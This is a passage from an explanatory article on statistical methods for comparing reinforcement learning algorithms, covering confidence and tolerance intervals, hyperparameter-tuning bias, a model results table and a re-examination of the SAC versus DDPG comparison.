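On a task in which the agent pushes a block to a goal, three of the algorithms Tomilin and colleagues tested earned rewards of 25 to 34 with PPO's clipping range at 0.3. With the range at 0.1 and nothing else changed, all three earned about 81 and overtook FOCOPS, which had been ahead of them. An interval of ±30% around 34 reaches only 44, well short of 81. More seeds at 0.3 would have narrowed the interval and made the wrong ranking look more certain.

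A paper should therefore state whether its interval covers only the reported setting or the whole search, as bootstrapped two-stage tuning does.

A confidence interval also does not show how far one user's result may fall from the average. If the walker's runs have a standard deviation of 500, then 30 runs estimate the average to within about 190 points, but one trained agent in ten will still score more than 820 points away from it. More runs reduce only the first figure. To describe the spread among agents, Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*, which estimates the range that contains a stated share of agents, such as 90%. They also advise against plotting standard errors, which readers easily mistake for 95% intervals. With ten runs, a band of one standard error either side of the measured average covers the true average only about 66% of the time.

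### The case against overall rankings

Pablo Samuel Castro, who wrote *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, also co-wrote the Atari 100k study, so he knows the statistics behind the aggregate results he objects to. He compared DQN and Rainbow using interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals, and their order changed with the choice of games. Rankings can also change with the length of training, which in Atari papers has ranged from 400,000 frames to 200 million.

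Castro wants researchers to ask which games improved, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers saw the same pattern, and whether it holds when the hyperparameters change. The answers could help someone with a new task judge whether it resembles the games where the method did well, which they can't tell from an average over 26 games.

But analysing each game separately can also mislead. If two methods are identical, 26 tests at the 5% level have about a 74% chance of producing at least one significant difference, and a researcher can usually think of a reason for it afterwards. Five runs per game are also too few to detect most differences in a single game, though 130 runs across the benchmark may be enough to detect an overall difference.

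The sensible compromise is to name one overall statistic and the list of environments before the experiment, then report that statistic with a confidence interval. The paper should also show every environment's score and treat patterns among the scores as ideas to test on new seeds. Castro takes a similar position, asking for confidence intervals and full distributions of returns.

### A model results table

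Methods P and Q from the sensitivity example can illustrate a complete table. Suppose each method's three settings are learning rates, all other hyperparameters stay fixed, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. The scores are averages over the two environments.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Search range (learning rate) | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 | The same |
| Pilot | 0.00003 and 0.003 also tried; worse in both environments | The same |
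| Settings in the main search | 3 | 3 |
| Tuning runs | 90 (30 pilot, 60 search) | 90 |
| Reporting runs, on new seeds | 180 (30 per setting and environment) | 180 |
| Tuned separately in each environment | 0.925 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |
| Best fixed setting | 0.65 ± 0.03 (at 0.0003) | 0.70 ± 0.03 (at 0.0001) |
| Median setting | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Worst setting | 0.575 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
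| Diverged runs, counted as 0 | 6 of 180 | 0 of 180 |

Both methods do best at 0.0001 in one environment and 0.001 in the other, the two ends of the search range. Without the pilot, a reader would have good reason to suspect that better values lie outside that range.

*Settings and tuning runs.* The pilot took 30 runs per method (five learning rates, two environments, three seeds), and the main search took 60 (three rates, two environments, ten seeds). From these numbers, a reader can see that both methods had the same number of tuning runs and can estimate how much compute it would take to repeat the search.

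With only three settings, it is practical for the researcher to rerun all of them on fresh seeds to get the scores to report. In a search of 200, it would be enough to rerun the chosen settings and a random sample of the rest, and to label the median and worst scores as estimates from that sample.

*The four scores.* The table reports four scores: the tuned score, the score of the best fixed setting, the median and the worst. The median shows what a user can expect from a plausible value picked without tuning, and the worst shows how bad an unlucky pick within the range could be. Q's settings 0.0001 and 0.0003 tie at 0.70. The rule for ties, fixed in advance, was to take the setting with the higher score in its worse environment.

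The ±0.03 interval covers only variation between seeds. In the first environment, Q's two best settings differ by 0.05, so a search with ten seeds per setting would pick a different one about one time in seven. This would lower Q's result by about 0.025 on average, which doesn't change any conclusion here, but the paper should mention it.

All six of P's diverged runs happened at a learning rate of 0.001 in the first environment. Leaving them out would have raised P's score for that setting from 0.575 to 0.60 and made P look slightly more robust than it is.

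The table supports this conclusion:

> With a learning rate tuned separately in each environment, P scored 0.195 higher than Q (95% interval 0.16 to 0.23). With one learning rate for both environments, Q scored 0.05 higher than P (0.01 to 0.09).

Q's worst setting scores higher than P's best fixed one, 0.68 to 0.65, but the difference falls just short of significance, at 1.64 standard errors when a one-sided test needs 1.66. Adding seeds until the test passed would raise the false-alarm rate, so the number of reporting runs should be settled beforehand. A claim that Q is easier to tune in general would need evidence from more than two environments and more than one hyperparameter.

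### Questions for a published comparison

Few papers provide all of this, even where conferences use checklists. When an item is missing, a reader can still ask what problem the omission might conceal and which method it would favour. The questions below start with faults that can reverse a result no matter how many runs the paper includes.

| Question | What a missing answer could hide | Which way the bias runs |
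|---|---|---|
| Which scores does the paper compare? | A tuned new method against a baseline at its defaults | Towards the new method |
| Does the baseline match its own published score? | A faulty program or settings meant for another task | Towards the new method |
| What ranges did the researchers search, and was any best value at an end? | Good settings outside the range | Against the method whose range is too narrow, usually the baseline |
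| How many settings did each method get? | Unequal searches | Towards the method with more; if both had few, towards the one with fewer hyperparameters |
| Did the reported scores come from new seeds? | Lucky tuning runs | Towards the method with more settings or noisier scores |
| Does the same scoring rule apply to both? | A maximum over training for one and a final score for the other | Towards the method with the maximum |
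| Does the average include every run? | Dropped seeds or diverged runs | Towards the method that fails more often |
| How many agents did the researchers train? | Chance | Either way, but mostly towards the new method in published work, because wins are easier to publish |
| When did they choose the environments and the length of training? | Losses elsewhere | Towards the new method |
| Does the interval cover the choice of setting? | A ranking that another search would reverse | Either way |

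For a worst-versus-best claim, the reader should also check that the new method's range is not too narrow.

Patterson and colleagues went through several of these questions when they re-examined a result from the paper that introduced SAC. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that SAC clearly beat DDPG on HalfCheetah, with five runs each. With 30 runs and the procedure the paper describes, SAC's average was lower than the published one. Several examples in the public code begin with 10,000 random actions, which the paper does not mention, and adding this phase brought the average back up.

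The published learning curves also had narrower bands. Patterson and colleagues came closest to them by keeping only the best five of 30 seeds, but this doesn't show that Haarnoja and colleagues selected seeds the same way. The bands run from the lowest score to the highest, and for normally distributed data the range of five runs is on average 57% as wide as the range of 30. The number of runs can therefore explain much of the difference in width.

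The baseline made the biggest difference to the conclusion. The original experiment may have run DDPG through a software wrapper that seems to handle the end of an episode incorrectly. When Patterson and colleagues gave DDPG hyperparameters already published for it and a simpler kind of random exploration, it did at least as well as SAC, and probably better, as long as neither method began with the random phase. Adding the random phase improved both. This evidence covers only one robot, so it doesn't overturn SAC's results on others. But the untuned baseline and the possible bug both favoured SAC in the original experiment, as expected from the table.

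Knowing the direction of a bias can also make a result more convincing. If the new method had fewer settings, less tuning or a smaller network than the baseline and still won, the unequal treatment cannot explain its lead. Patterson and colleagues suggest handicapping one's own method in this way when a fully fair comparison would require too many resources.

The size of a reporting bias matters as well as its direction. Suppose a paper reports 4,500 for a new method on the walker and 3,000 for a baseline. The new method's score is the best of 50 single runs, one per setting, and the baseline's is an average of many runs at a well-tuned setting. If runs have a standard deviation of 500, luck in picking the best could account for up to about 1,100 points of the 1,500-point lead. The new method may still be better, but the results support a lead closer to 400 points. If the new method had scored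 6,000, the same flaw would have left a lead of about 1,900, and the reader could accept the ranking while doubting the margin.
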